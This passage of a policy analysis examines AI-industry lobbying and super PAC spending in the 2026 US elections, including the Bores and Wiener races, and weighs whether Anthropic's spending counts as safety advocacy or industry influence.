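The other four together outspent Anthropic by almost seven to one. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026) and $5.9 million in the third (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Its nine-month total was about $19 million. These totals overstate the pressure on safety rules, because Meta also lobbied on privacy, child safety and energy.

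They also cover only Washington. Congress passed no frontier AI law, which suited most of the industry, but it also went against most of the industry's interests by refusing to override state laws.

Election money was more evenly matched. Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants light regulation and a single national set of rules, faced Public First, a rival that wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million, or 42 per cent, on one candidate.

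#### Bores and Wiener

That candidate was Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Including other pro-safety funds, Rogelberg puts the spending at $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 per cent of the vote.

The result was hardly a victory for Leading the Future. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. On election night he told both companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Lasher was also the favourite and had $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so his win does not show that the attacks worked.

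Calvin told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. That may be true, but $19 million of spending in his favour could have had the same effect. Calvin's organisation also shared Bores's position on the issue.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco. His opponent, Connie Chan, conceded on 4 November (Torrez and Seldon, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*, 2026). Pelosi had opposed SB 1047 and had endorsed Chan (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). The result is not a clear verdict on AI safety, because Wiener had a long record on other subjects and voters were choosing between two local Democrats. It does show that writing two AI safety bills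 did not end his political career in the AI industry's home city.

One or two races are enough to disprove a sweeping claim, such as that AI money always wins or that regulating AI ends a politician's career, but not to estimate how many votes the money moved. That would take many close races with similar candidates and different amounts of spending, and Leading the Future mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

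The November results are therefore easy to misread, because a fund can inflate its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win, as White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency fund that AI super PACs took as their model, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races.

Leading the Future also lost the competitive general election on which it spent the most. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group's affiliates spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican who lost the state's Senate race. But Stan adds that most Republicans backed by either side of the AI fight lost. Democrats did well that night, and AI may have had little to do with these losses.

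Campaign money can also influence politicians without changing election results. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians that the industry will come after them if they lead a push for regulation without it. If a legislator quietly drops a bill for that reason, the election returns won't show it. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, did not drop his AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to. He campaigned against AI money and won his June race for the state senate.

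### Anthropic's double position

Much of this accounting depends on Anthropic, which Dario and Daniela Amodei and their colleagues founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI over disagreements about safety. But Anthropic also sells AI models in competition with OpenAI and Google, and a rule that suits its business may not suit anyone else.

Anthropic's spending serves both purposes. Axios reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company lobbied on AI safety standards, Pentagon purchasing, AI in health care and export controls. The government had used export controls in June to restrict Anthropic's own models, so some of that lobbying was to protect its own business. Earle reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, a non-profit in the Public First network. According to Sledge, Anthropic barred the money from being spent on elections. But a gift that pays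 for a group's other work still helps its campaigns, because it frees other donations to fund them.

Anthropic's involvement has also hurt its allies. Kovacevich believes that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not promoted state laws. He represents companies on the other side, but the timing is consistent with his claim, because the fund started in August 2025, after Anthropic had become involved in state legislation.

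The same facts support different verdicts depending on where Anthropic belongs:

| Evidence | Anthropic as part of the safety community | Anthropic as industry |
|---|---|---|
| First safety framework, 2023 | The community tried out its own idea | A company took up an outside idea |
| Changes to SB 1047, August 2024 | Advocates helped dilute their own bill | A company diluted a safety bill |
| Endorsement of SB 53, September 2025 | Advocates gained a wealthy ally | A company backed duties it already met |
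| Lobbying, April to June 2026 | About $2 million for safety, $13.5 million from other companies | About $15.4 million from industry |
| $40 million for Public First Action | The community can now match its opponents | AI companies and their investors pay for both sides |

On the first reading, the AI safety community has gained a great deal of power since 2023, and its lobbyists now meet White House officials. On the second, the fight over federal policy is largely between AI companies, and the non-profits contribute ideas and drafting but little money.

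The conclusion about the state laws changes less. Safety groups were sponsoring SB 1047 while Anthropic was still asking for changes to it. The Future of Life Institute's record of company positions in the summer of 2025 lists no Anthropic position on the RAISE Act, which had passed both houses that June. So the non-profits and their allies in the legislatures could get frontier AI bills passed without Anthropic leading the effort, though they could not stop two governors from rejecting the strictest parts.

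Classifying Anthropic's actions one at a time would be fairer. Its lobbying is best counted as safety influence when independent safety groups want the same rule and the rule would disadvantage Anthropic. Amodei's November proposal for a compulsory wait before using a much stronger model in research passes that test, because the wait would slow Anthropic's own work. Anthropic's 2024 requests to soften SB 1047 fail it. Its endorsement of SB 53 is harder to classify because, although the non-profits also wanted the law, it required little that Anthropic was not already doing.
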